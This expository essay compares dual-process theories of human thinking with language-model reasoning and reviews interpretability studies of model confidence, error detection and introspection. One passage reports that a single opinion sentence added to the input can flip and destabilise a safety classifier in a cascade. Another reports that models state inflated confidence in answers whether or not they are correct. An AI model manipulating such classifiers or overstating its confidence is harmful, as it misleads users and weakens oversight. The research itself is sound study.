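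They also object that people are aware of how right an answer feels, anywhere from completely wrong to completely right, while the new model seems to imply that they are aware only of high uncertainty. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since U also takes every value from 0 to 1 and De Neys suggests combining the two accounts. Their more useful point is that a process can detect the need for more thought without having the better answer, because it only needs a cue that tends to accompany errors.

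Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, criticise the rule for stopping. If deliberation continues while U is above the threshold, a person who can't resolve a conflict will never stop. In Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model, people require less confidence as time passes, and they also have a time limit, after which they may say "I don't know" or ask for help. In the formula, the threshold would rise over time, so someone stuck at a U of 0.9 would stop once the threshold passed 0.9. De Neys discusses the drawbacks of continuing to think, but as a possible addition to his model.

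Ackerman and Morsanyi also point out that instructions, time pressure, anxiety and ability all affect how long people think. A model with one fixed threshold can't explain why the same person would check an answer in an exam but not in casual conversation.

### Does thinking involve two kinds of process?

Some psychologists reject the division into two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh, in a commentary published with De Neys's article, argue that the switch problem exists only because theorists assumed two systems. They point to evidence that speed, effort and intention don't reliably occur together. Some fast processes are intentional, for example, and some spontaneous ones take effort. They prefer a model in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation, without having to compare a fast answer with a slow one.

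*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) quotes several earlier critics of dual theories. Magda Osman wrote in 2004 that the evidence for these theories "is consistent with single-system accounts". Others call the concepts vague or argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich accept some of this criticism. They have replaced the terms "System 1" and "System 2" with Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because the older terms wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems.

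They also reject defining the two types by long lists of contrasts, such as unconscious versus conscious or biased versus correct. On their account, Type 2 processing needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while using it. It also lets people reason about imagined situations while keeping them separate from what they believe to be real. Type 1 processing runs autonomously and doesn't need working memory. Type 1 processing is usually faster, but speed isn't part of the definition, and Type 2 processing can produce wrong answers.

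The evidence for two-system theories includes experiments with syllogisms. People accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Time pressure or a memory task makes people rely more on believability and less on logic. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more and rely less on both.

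The result shows that judging validity takes more time and working memory than judging believability. A single process that picks up believability sooner than validity would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove that two kinds of process are involved. Evans and Stanovich also cite brain imaging to support their distinction. However, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, describe a later meta-analysis that linked such tasks to brain regions involved in control but did not clearly separate the two kinds of thinking. They suggest that both may use the same neural circuits.

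### Slow thinking as a series of fast steps

If the two kinds of thinking share circuits, slow thinking might consist of fast processes working in sequence. In long division, for example, most people can't see at once that 4,836 divided by 12 is 403, but they can see that 12 goes into 48 four times, write down the 4 and move on to the next digits. At each step, they use fast processes to recognise a small problem, solve it and choose what to do next. The written numbers carry results from one step to the next, as inner speech or mental images can when someone reasons silently.

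On this view, slow thinking is a virtual system, a pattern of activity in other processes with no machinery of its own. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi trace hierarchical theories of this kind to the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Keith Frankish. The view explains why slow thinking uses so much working memory, which has to hold the words or images, and why people can often report its steps. It also allows a limited form of exclusivity, since fast thinking can solve every step of the division but can't produce 403 directly.

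### How a language model does the same jobs

A reasoning language model can be compared with De Neys's model of human thinking and with a system that joins a fast model to a slower one.

| | People, in De Neys's model | One language model that reasons | Fast model joined to a slower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the fast and slow work | Intuitive and deliberate processes, possibly in shared circuits | One network, run a few times or thousands of times | Two separate models |
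| What triggers more thinking | U above a threshold | A choice of token, or a setting outside the model | Low confidence in the fast answer |
| What stops it | U below the threshold | A choice of token, or a length limit | The slower model finishes |
| What does the monitoring | A fast process that compares intuitions | No dedicated part | The fast model's confidence and a rule that reads it |

A language model uses the same weights for the first token of a quick answer and the five-thousandth token of a long piece of reasoning. In some models, each token uses only part of the network, but that part is selected anew for every token, and the selection doesn't divide the network into a fast part and a slow part. Quick answers and long reasoning differ in the text the network has to work with. Once the model has written "48 ÷ 12 = 4", later forward passes can use that result.

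One forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so a model can solve some problems reliably only by writing intermediate steps. Exclusivity therefore holds in a limited form for language models too. They also face the switch problem, because the pass that begins a quick answer can't compare it with a better answer that it can't compute.

For a language model, as for people, a cue that tends to accompany errors would be enough to prompt longer reasoning. Training could also teach a model when reasoning helps, much as people learn this in the account that Melnikoff and Bargh prefer. If developers reward correct final answers, training can make long reasoning more likely on the kinds of problem where it has helped. But a model might then reason at length about every geometry problem, including those it would have got right immediately, because it would have learned which kinds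 of problem are usually hard without detecting whether a particular answer is wrong.

Within the limits that the developer sets, whether a language model continues reasoning depends on which token is chosen next. Suppose a model has just written a draft answer and gives a probability of 0.7 to the token that ends its reasoning, 0.2 to "Wait" and 0.1 to everything else. If the software always picks the most likely token, the reasoning ends. If it samples at random according to these probabilities, about one run in five continues with "Wait", although the model's activations up to that point are identical in every run. The design doesn't guarantee that "Wait" would be more probable if the draft were wrong.

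Calculating U from the probabilities of two possible answers would add nothing to ordinary token confidence, because if the probabilities are p and 1 − p, with p the larger, U is just 2(1 − p). Probabilities also can't show whether two answers had equally strong or equally weak support. Two options with raw scores of 1 each get the same probabilities as two with scores of 9 each, which is the problem De Neys noticed in the formula. A high U also wouldn't by itself make the model reason, because the standard software uses the probabilities only to pick the next token.

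Reasoning ends when the software picks the token that marks its end, or when it reaches a length limit. The model may have become more certain by then, but the design doesn't require it. The design also doesn't include an equivalent of the falling confidence requirement that Ackerman and Morsanyi describe. A model could learn to stop at a lower level of certainty as its reasoning grows longer, because each forward pass can take account of the text so far, but we could only tell whether it does from its behaviour.

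A standard language model has no part reserved for judging its own answers, so any monitoring has to happen in the same layers that produce the text. This is possible, since the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are part of the ordinary network. A model can also write down a doubt and respond to it in later passes. Neither possibility shows whether the model evaluates an answer separately (second-order confidence) or just reuses the signal that selected it (first-order confidence).

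On the virtual-system view, people and language models are more alike on all four points. In both, one set of processes works in short steps, passes on results in symbols and determines when to continue. But a person doing long division in their head can hold only a few digits at a time, while a language model can draw on thousands of tokens of earlier text. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its reliance on limited working memory, so their definition doesn't transfer easily to language models.

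### "System 1" and "System 2" as labels for models

Researchers disagree about which language models belong to which system. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to System 1 because they respond quickly without a long stage of reasoning, and compares reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls ordinary language models, including GPT-4, "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. It reserves "System 1" for models that choose among fixed options in one or a few passes.

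Li and colleagues' labels are based on how much a model writes before its answer, and Roitman's on the difference between text generation and a single decision. Both differences are real, but neither is a fixed property of a network. Some of OpenAI's models can answer with or without reasoning, depending on the effort setting, so Li and colleagues' labels would put the same weights in both systems. A model without reasoning training can also write out intermediate steps if prompted to.

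The same is true of Roitman's distinction. Part of the argument is that an ordinary language model must be run many times to estimate how likely it is to answer "yes" to a question. Estimating that probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97 attempts. But when the model must reply with a single word, one forward pass gives its probability for "yes", if the software provides it. Roitman describes an evaluation that scored Qwen and Gemma models this way.

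The labels can also lead readers to assume abilities that nobody has tested. Li and colleagues associate System 2 with more accurate, less biased judgement, and they interpret words such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in the output of o1 and o3 as careful verification. But people can also use slow thinking to look for reasons to support a wrong intuition. Reasoning training has greatly improved models' results in mathematics and programming, but this doesn't show that they write "Wait" more often after a mistake than after a correct step. A quick answer can also involve more than a simple association, as when Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single forward pass.

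Roitman uses the terms as an analogy to organise different designs and does not claim that the models think as people do. This use is harmless, but "one forward pass" and "reasoning before the answer" describe the difference more exactly.

### Testing a separate module for slow thinking

Even if most language models use one network for everything, a separate network for slow thinking might work better. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing each of two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen-3, with a second network called a coprocessor. The main network read the text. The coprocessor then read the main network's stored activations and returned a set of vectors, called latents, which the main network used to predict the next words. The latents let the pair do extra computation without writing any text.

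The researchers got the best results when they trained both networks together. They compared this version with a single network that had the same number of latents and no coprocessor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five general benchmarks, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on logic questions (ProsQA).

| Test | One network | Paired networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, average of five general benchmarks | 48.1 | 48.5 |
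| Qwen-3, average of five general benchmarks | 40.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-3, GSM8K | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen-3, ProsQA | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the single network nearly matches the pair. This is true in four of the six rows, but the pair leads by 5 points in one and almost 9 in the other. The pair also had about twice as many weights, so its lead doesn't show that separating the networks helped. Further training had itself lowered Qwen-3's benchmark scores, which makes the largest gap hard to interpret.

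For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a single GPT-2 with about as many weights as the pair, and it predicted text better. This comparison also has limits, because the coprocessor started from scratch while its partner was already trained, and the test didn't include reasoning problems.

The researchers also examined whether the latents had different functions, and found that most carried overlapping information. After general training, the main directions in which one latent varied accounted for an average of 99% of the variation in another. The figure was 91% after training on GSM8K and 94% after training on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65.

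When the researchers added a penalty for this overlap, accuracy on four-number Countdown problems rose from 51.1% to 62.6% with 16 latents. But the penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and didn't consistently improve results on GSM8K. Training can push a second network's latents to specialise, but being separate doesn't by itself give the network a distinct role. These experiments also didn't test switching, since the coprocessor ran on every problem.

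### Changing an answer without writing

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that can revise an answer without a second network or written reasoning. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so researchers can read off its answer after each one. Cui and Ye gave it 260 questions with four options each and recorded its preferred option through 30 repetitions, with the options in 25 different orders.

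In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three repetitions and later changed to another. For example, when a question said that starfish are not fish and asked what they are, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". Of the abandoned answers, 72% were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model ended at the right answer in 52% of the changes.

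Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%. But the abandoned answers they list are all wrong options, and each question had three of those, so one third is a better comparison. The 72% is still far above that. Their list doesn't make clear how often, if ever, the model abandoned a right answer, so one can't calculate how much the changes helped overall.

They also report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model changed its answer, and conclude that changing answers made the model more accurate. The 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39% if 52% of the changed answers were correct. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, which is worse than guessing. But the two groups contain different questions, so comparing the early and final answers to the same questions would better test whether revision helps.

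To vary the difficulty, the researchers replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. The model's preferences took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible. When none of the options was right, its probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 repetitions. This suggests that its uncertainty responds to the problem. However, the researchers fixed the number of repetitions at 30, so the model couldn't run longer on hard questions. A network can therefore reverse an early answer using the same layers throughout, without a separate monitor or a decision to continue.

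### Systems that join a fast model to a slow one

Some AI systems do have separate fast and slow parts. Roitman describes models that receive a text and a fixed set of options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and return a probability for each option. These models take about 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a typical language model. In a cascade, the fast model handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a slower model.

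If the cascade passes on a share α of its cases, the average cost per case is

(1 − α) × C₁ + α × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the fast model and C₂ that of the slow one. When the slow model costs 100 times as much and receives 20% of the cases, the average is 20.8 times the cost of the fast model, or about a fifth of the cost of sending everything to the slow one. (Strictly, the fast model also runs on the cases it passes on, which raises the figure to 21.)

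The formula doesn't include errors. Suppose the fast model gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong and sends the slow model the 20 in which it is least confident. If its confidence ranks cases perfectly, the slow model receives all 10 errors. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, the slow model receives only 2 of them on average, for the same amount of computation. Having two separate models makes switching possible, but how useful switching is depends on the fast model's discrimination.

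In a cascade, the fast model's low confidence can also be a useful reason to pass a case to the slow model even when the fast model can't produce the better answer itself, such as a proof or program. As in De Neys's model, the errors that don't get passed on are those made with high confidence.

The switch can also be manipulated. Roitman cites an experiment in which adding one sentence of opinion to the input reversed 12% of a fast model's decisions and lowered its confidence below a threshold of 0.8 on 38% of the decisions it had been confident about. If that happened in the example above, the share passed on would rise from 20% to about 50%, and the average cost would more than double.

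Cao and colleagues' retry program falls between a cascade and a single model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the monitoring and the program provided much of the control.

### What the architecture can settle

A standard language model has no second network to monitor the first, so the claim that its System 2 watches over its System 1 cannot be literally true. When the model reasons for longer, either it gave enough probability to a token that continued the reasoning, or something outside it, such as a setting or a program, made it continue.

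A single network can monitor its answers. De Neys makes the same point about people, treating uncertainty monitoring as a distinct function that doesn't need its own system. Conversely, a second network may do much the same work as the first, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found. The number of networks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model monitors its answers.

Three models with the same design could differ in when they write "Wait" after a draft answer. One might write it after a tenth of its drafts, whatever the question, another mostly on geometry problems, because checking those helped in training, and the third mostly after wrong drafts. A diagram of the layers would not show these differences, and the second and third models could look alike on a test where geometry problems caused most of the errors.

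Researchers could tell these models apart by collecting right and wrong draft answers to the same question and comparing the probability of "Wait" after each. Only the model that responds to errors should show a consistent difference. To find out whether an internal confidence signal causes that difference, they would also have to change the signal.

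## Interventions inside models: where confidence arises and whether it detects errors

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its activations while it runs and measure how its output changes. This lets them test whether the model's stated confidence depends on the same signal that determined the answer or on a partly separate evaluation. The distinction comes from research on human decisions, where it helps explain how people notice their own mistakes.

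### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, explain the difference with a task in which a person says whether something is moving left or right. The person receives a noisy signal X, which averages −1 for leftward movement and 1 for rightward movement, and answers "right" if X is above zero.

In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same X as the choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, then

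P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X))

This gives a confidence of 0.73 when X is 0.5 and 0.52 when X is 0.05. "Right" is less than 50% likely only when X is below zero, and in that case the person answers "left". Confidence in the chosen answer therefore never falls below 0.5, so the person can never conclude that the other answer was better.

People do notice such errors, often very quickly. One possible reason is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If a new signal of −1.2 follows the original 0.5, the total is −0.7, and the probability that "right" was correct falls to 0.20.

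In a second-order model, the choice and the confidence depend on two different but related signals, and the choice itself is evidence about the correct answer. Suppose a person chooses "right", the noise in the two signals is unrelated, and the confidence signal is −0.7. Based on this signal alone, the probability that "right" is correct is 0.20. But with this much noise, people choose "right" 84% of the time when it is correct and 16% of the time when it isn't, so the choice raises the probability to 0.57. If the confidence signal is −1.5, the probability is only 0.21 even after counting the choice, and the person would conclude that the choice was probably a mistake. When the two signals are identical, the model becomes first-order.

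The second-order model predicts that people judge their accuracy better when they have information about their own response. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports this effect in two experiments. The model also predicts lower overall confidence, which appeared in only one experiment.

### Can a first-order system doubt its own answer?

A language model's first-order confidence is its token confidence. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the chosen answer had the highest token confidence by definition. They argue that a purely first-order model therefore could not detect its own errors.

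This argument works for a choice between two answers, but most questions have more than two. If a model gives one painter's name a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest over dozens of other names, greedy decoding picks that name, even though the model's own probabilities make it 70% likely to be wrong. A first-order system could therefore flag an answer as probably wrong whenever its token confidence was below some threshold, but it couldn't identify another answer with a higher probability.

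That limit has an exception, because greedy decoding selects one token at a time and so can produce the less probable of two names. Suppose one name begins with a token of probability 0.40 and continues with one of 0.50, which gives 0.20 for the whole name. Another begins with 0.35 and continues with 0.90, which gives 0.32. Greedy decoding produces the first name because its first token is more probable.

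So a model's answering "no" when asked whether its trivia answer is correct does not by itself show second-order confidence. Better evidence would be a confidence signal that arises separately from the choice of answer, or one that predicts which errors the model catches when token confidence does not predict this.

### Locating the confidence signal

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a signal, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. After the model answered trivia questions, they gave it a new prompt with each question and its answer. The answer was followed by a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence ratings, and finally "Confidence:". The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

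The model might work out its confidence only at the final colon, after the prompt has asked for it, or it might form a confidence signal while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow. If those activations influence the rating, the model formed part of its confidence before the request.

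**Steering** tests whether changing the activations at a given position can change the rating. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance" to get a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just represent correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

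This result counts against the idea that a usable confidence signal forms only at the final colon. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, since steering of similar size one token later had no effect. But steering adds something from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on the line break.

**Patching** tests whether the ordinary activations at a position carry enough information to affect the rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of high-confidence answers with averages from other answers, which reduced the model's ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, so the line break carries some of the relevant information. Restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers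 recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from the activations there.

**Noising** tests whether the model needs the information. The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with an average from 100 other answers, half with high confidence and half with low. This disrupted some ratings, so the model does use the signal at the line break. The disruption was partial, which suggests that other positions or layers can provide some of the same information.

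These results could still mean that the line break holds a copy of the answer, which later layers evaluate. A swapping experiment addresses this by moving activations at the line break from one question to another of similar length. Ratings fell when a high-confidence answer received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose in the opposite case. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect. If the activations held only a copied answer, it would fit the new question badly wherever it came from, so the swap should not raise the rating.

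Swapping doesn't show exactly what the signal represents. The signal might be an evaluation of the answer, but it might also reflect how familiar the topic is, since models tend to be more confident about familiar topics.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the process as automatic, but the prompt began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given earlier, which could have encouraged it to evaluate the answer. The experiments show that confidence forms before the request for a rating, but they don't show that it forms in every ordinary conversation.

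### How the signal reaches the rating

To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions so that information couldn't pass directly from one to the other. They used both the long prompt and a short one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | Both | About 10% |
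| From the final colon to the line break | Short | About 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | Short | About 20% |
| From all later tokens to the line break | Long | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the answer | Long | 70% |
| From all later tokens except the line break to the answer | Long | 40% |

The control, blocking attention from the final colon to an irrelevant token, also changed about 10% of ratings, so the effect in the top row is no larger than the control's. This rules out the idea that the model computes its confidence at the final colon by attending directly to the question and answer. In the short prompt, blocking attention from the line break to the answer had the most effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking it from the colon to the line break had the most effect in layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the line break and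 then to the rating.

In the long prompt, blocking only the direct path from the final colon to the line break had no more effect than the control did. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the colon and the line break, and these could relay the information.

The bottom two rows of the table suggest that information from the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. Blocking attention to the answer from every position except the line break still changed 40% of ratings. Some of the confidence may therefore form in the instruction tokens, after the request for a rating has begun. Kumaran and colleagues also describe retrieval from the line break as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

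### Does the rating just repeat token confidence?

If stated confidence simply repeated token confidence, the two should vary together. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average and the lowest value. Together, these summaries explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. These are substantial shares because the ratings were noisy. Ratings of the same answers in two separate runs explained only 40% of each other's variation.

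However, the six summaries cover only the tokens the model generated and leave out how it spread probability over the alternative tokens, which is also first-order information. In Cacioli's test of Gemma 3 4B, that spread separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did.

Interventions at the colon just before the answer help fill this gap. The model computes the probabilities of all possible first answer tokens at the colon, including those it doesn't choose, but steering, patching and noising there had no effect on the rating. Together with the other results, this is good evidence that Gemma's stated confidence draws on an evaluation made after the answer, and so is second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense.

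In these experiments, probes could read confidence from the token after the line break, but interventions there didn't change the rating. Probes alone therefore can't show whether the model uses the information they detect to produce its rating.

### Which errors the model catches

The error-detection study tested whether activations at the same line break also help Gemma judge its answers. The model marked each of its 7,227 trivia answers "Y" (correct) or "N" (incorrect). It marked 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones "Y". An "N" was a useful warning, since about five in six of the answers marked "N" were wrong. Answers marked "Y" were right about 82% of the time, only a little above the model's overall accuracy of 75.5%.

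Kumaran and colleagues then tested how well verbal and token confidence predicted Gemma's verdict on wrong answers alone. Here AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer Gemma endorsed has a higher score than one it rejected. It was 0.737 for verbal confidence but 0.481, no better than guessing, for token confidence. Another analysis in the paper gives 0.703 and 0.530, which doesn't change the conclusion.

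The argument about greedy decoding could not provide this kind of evidence. In Gemma, token confidence did not predict which errors the model rejected. It would have if a first-order system were simply rejecting answers with low token confidence.

The contrast was weaker in Qwen 2.5 7B. Among its wrong answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.655 and token confidence 0.534. Across all its answers, token confidence predicted the verdict better than verbal confidence did (0.750 against 0.703).

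Agreement between a model's confidence and its verdict shows that its judgements are consistent, not that they are accurate. Similarly, the probe that the researchers trained on activations at the line break predicted Gemma's verdict on an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Among wrong answers, it predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958. Across all answers, its score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

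Gemma rejected errors from other sources more often than its own. The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 questions, and they showed Gemma both these and its own answers, describing each as a candidate's answer. Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors, 31% of plausible errors by GPT-4o, 11% of obvious ones and 2% of answers unrelated to the question.

The comparison may overstate Gemma's bias towards its own answers. Its own errors all come from questions it got wrong, but it had correctly answered most of the questions with planted errors. A model can detect an error more easily when it can answer the question correctly. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of error only on questions Gemma had got wrong.

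Interventions show that the line break can support error detection, though the model doesn't depend on it. On a set of 1,000 questions, Gemma's sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Replacing the activations at the line break alone had no effect in any layer.

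The last token of the answer explains this difference. Replacing its activations at layer 27 lowered sensitivity to 0.82, and also replacing those at the line break lowered it to 0.31. The two positions seem to carry overlapping information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other. The study did not include a swap test, so part of the recovery from patching might come from restored information about the answer itself, which later tokens could then evaluate.

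### Which errors the model can repair

With greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, Gemma improved from 75.5% to 79.2% on its second attempt. Kumaran and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to the model's evaluation of its first answer.

Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra text in the new answers. The first prompt told Gemma to give no reasoning, but the second did not, and the new answers were typically longer and often included reasoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the second prompt without showing it its earlier answer and verdict.

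Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Verbal confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.524). A probe at the line break did slightly better (0.614), but that is too weak to help much in deciding which answers to retry.

When Gemma corrected GPT-4o's errors, the probe's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. But these corrections succeed mainly when Gemma already knows the answer, so the probe could be detecting knowledge of the topic.

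Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation for the verdict probe. They trained another probe to predict how often Gemma answered a question correctly in 20 attempts, and found that the two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the model's activations. They conclude that the error signal is independent of how well the model knows the topic.

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of independence, though, because different combinations of activations can carry overlapping information. In the same study, a probe trained on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the trivia probe (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), but it still predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934. The study's other control provides stronger evidence. Adding the verdict probe's score improved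 predictions of the second answer's correctness even after the researchers had accounted for the model's knowledge of the question.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

A model can have a useful internal signal and still state too much confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause this overconfidence, mainly in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the model favored high ratings before it wrote one, the researchers subtracted its average raw score for low ratings from its average for high ratings.

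They then replaced wrong answers with correct ones and selected the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They traced how the change spread through the network and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raised the rating. Keeping less than 0.6% of the connections between components preserved over 70% of the effect. Removing those connections reduced the models' bias towards high ratings by 74% to 79%.

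To test whether the components respond to correctness, the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen. In one case, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct, in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible but wrong | Priest | −7.71 |
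| Unrelated | Board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts, and tracing each one led to many of the same components. In these cases, the model's high confidence seems to depend on the answer being its original one, whether or not that answer is right.

This conclusion is limited because the researchers had set aside the cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence. A separate search on those cases found different components, and the two top-ten lists had none in common. So the models also have components that can raise confidence when an answer is correct, and the result describes one source of overconfidence, not the whole process behind a confidence rating.

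Zhao and colleagues next tried to reduce overconfidence by changing the top ten components while the model produced its rating. One method subtracted a fixed direction from the components' activations, and another replaced the activations with an average that was the same for every question. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
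| Steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering at strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Same average for every question | 0.018 | 0.161 |

These are large improvements in calibration, but the researchers don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The lowest ECE came from giving the components the same activations for every question, which removes whatever information they carried about individual answers. The weaker steering had a higher ECE but a better Brier score, which suggests it preserved more of the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

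Ordinary recalibration can reduce ECE just as well. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into expected accuracy, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008, but it needed labelled answers for half of the questions. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to outperform such methods. Their intervention is more useful as evidence that these components cause much of the inflated confidence.

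This evidence is compatible with the results from Gemma, because a rating could combine an evaluation formed around the answer with a general push towards high numbers in later layers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that calibration and stated confidence lie in different directions inside a model, which also suggests that the number a model states can differ from its internal information about its accuracy. However, the verdict probes show that different directions aren't necessarily independent. Nobody has yet traced both the evaluation and the upward push in the same model, so their combination remains a hypothesis.

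### Is this introspection?

The claim that a model evaluates its answers is weaker than the claim that it observes its own thinking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in this stronger sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which the paper calls privileged access. The report must also come from a state that represents something about another internal state, for example that the answer was a guess.

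Singh and colleagues tested two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier did at least as well using only the input, before any layer had processed it. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the data so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

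In the other experiment, from Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes detect that a researcher had steered their activations. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, then added trials in which only the prompt was unusual, such as one telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported these trials as interference with their activations. When they could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no interference. The models may have detected that something was odd without identifying what had happened inside them.

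Singh and colleagues did not test stated confidence, but their conditions help show how much the Gemma results establish. The error-detection study included a partial test of privileged access. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted Gemma's verdicts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.564. This rules out simple cues in the wording as an explanation for the verdicts. But another capable model might predict them just as well from the same question and answer, in which case Gemma's signal would be an ordinary judgement about a piece of text.

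Such a judgement can still be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense. They describe second-order confidence as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance, so it requires evidence partly separate from the choice but no special access to one's own mind. The interventions in Gemma support the weaker claim that its confidence is second-order in this sense, which may be all that matters to someone who wants a model to catch its errors.

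To support the stronger claim, Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a signal generalises to the right range of cases, whether the model uses it for purposes such as hedging or control, and whether it still follows the state it is meant to represent when the usual cue is absent. There is some evidence that models use such signals, since the line break influences ratings and verdicts, and steering confidence can change whether a model abstains. The test with misleading cues is harder to pass. When Claude 3.5 Haiku made its mistake about Andrej Karpathy, for example, its signal followed the familiarity of his name.

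### Longer reasoning and larger models

Most of these experiments used answers a few tokens long. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the line-break patching with Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and found the same general pattern. They also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, which could write up to 1,024 tokens before rating its answer.

In Magistral, patching and swapping activations at the line break still changed the rating, but noising them had no effect. Probes showed that information about the rating increased during the reasoning and peaked at its last token. The model could therefore draw on the reasoning text when the researchers disrupted the line break. To learn which activations the rating depends on, they would have to change several positions at once. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence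 cases to study.

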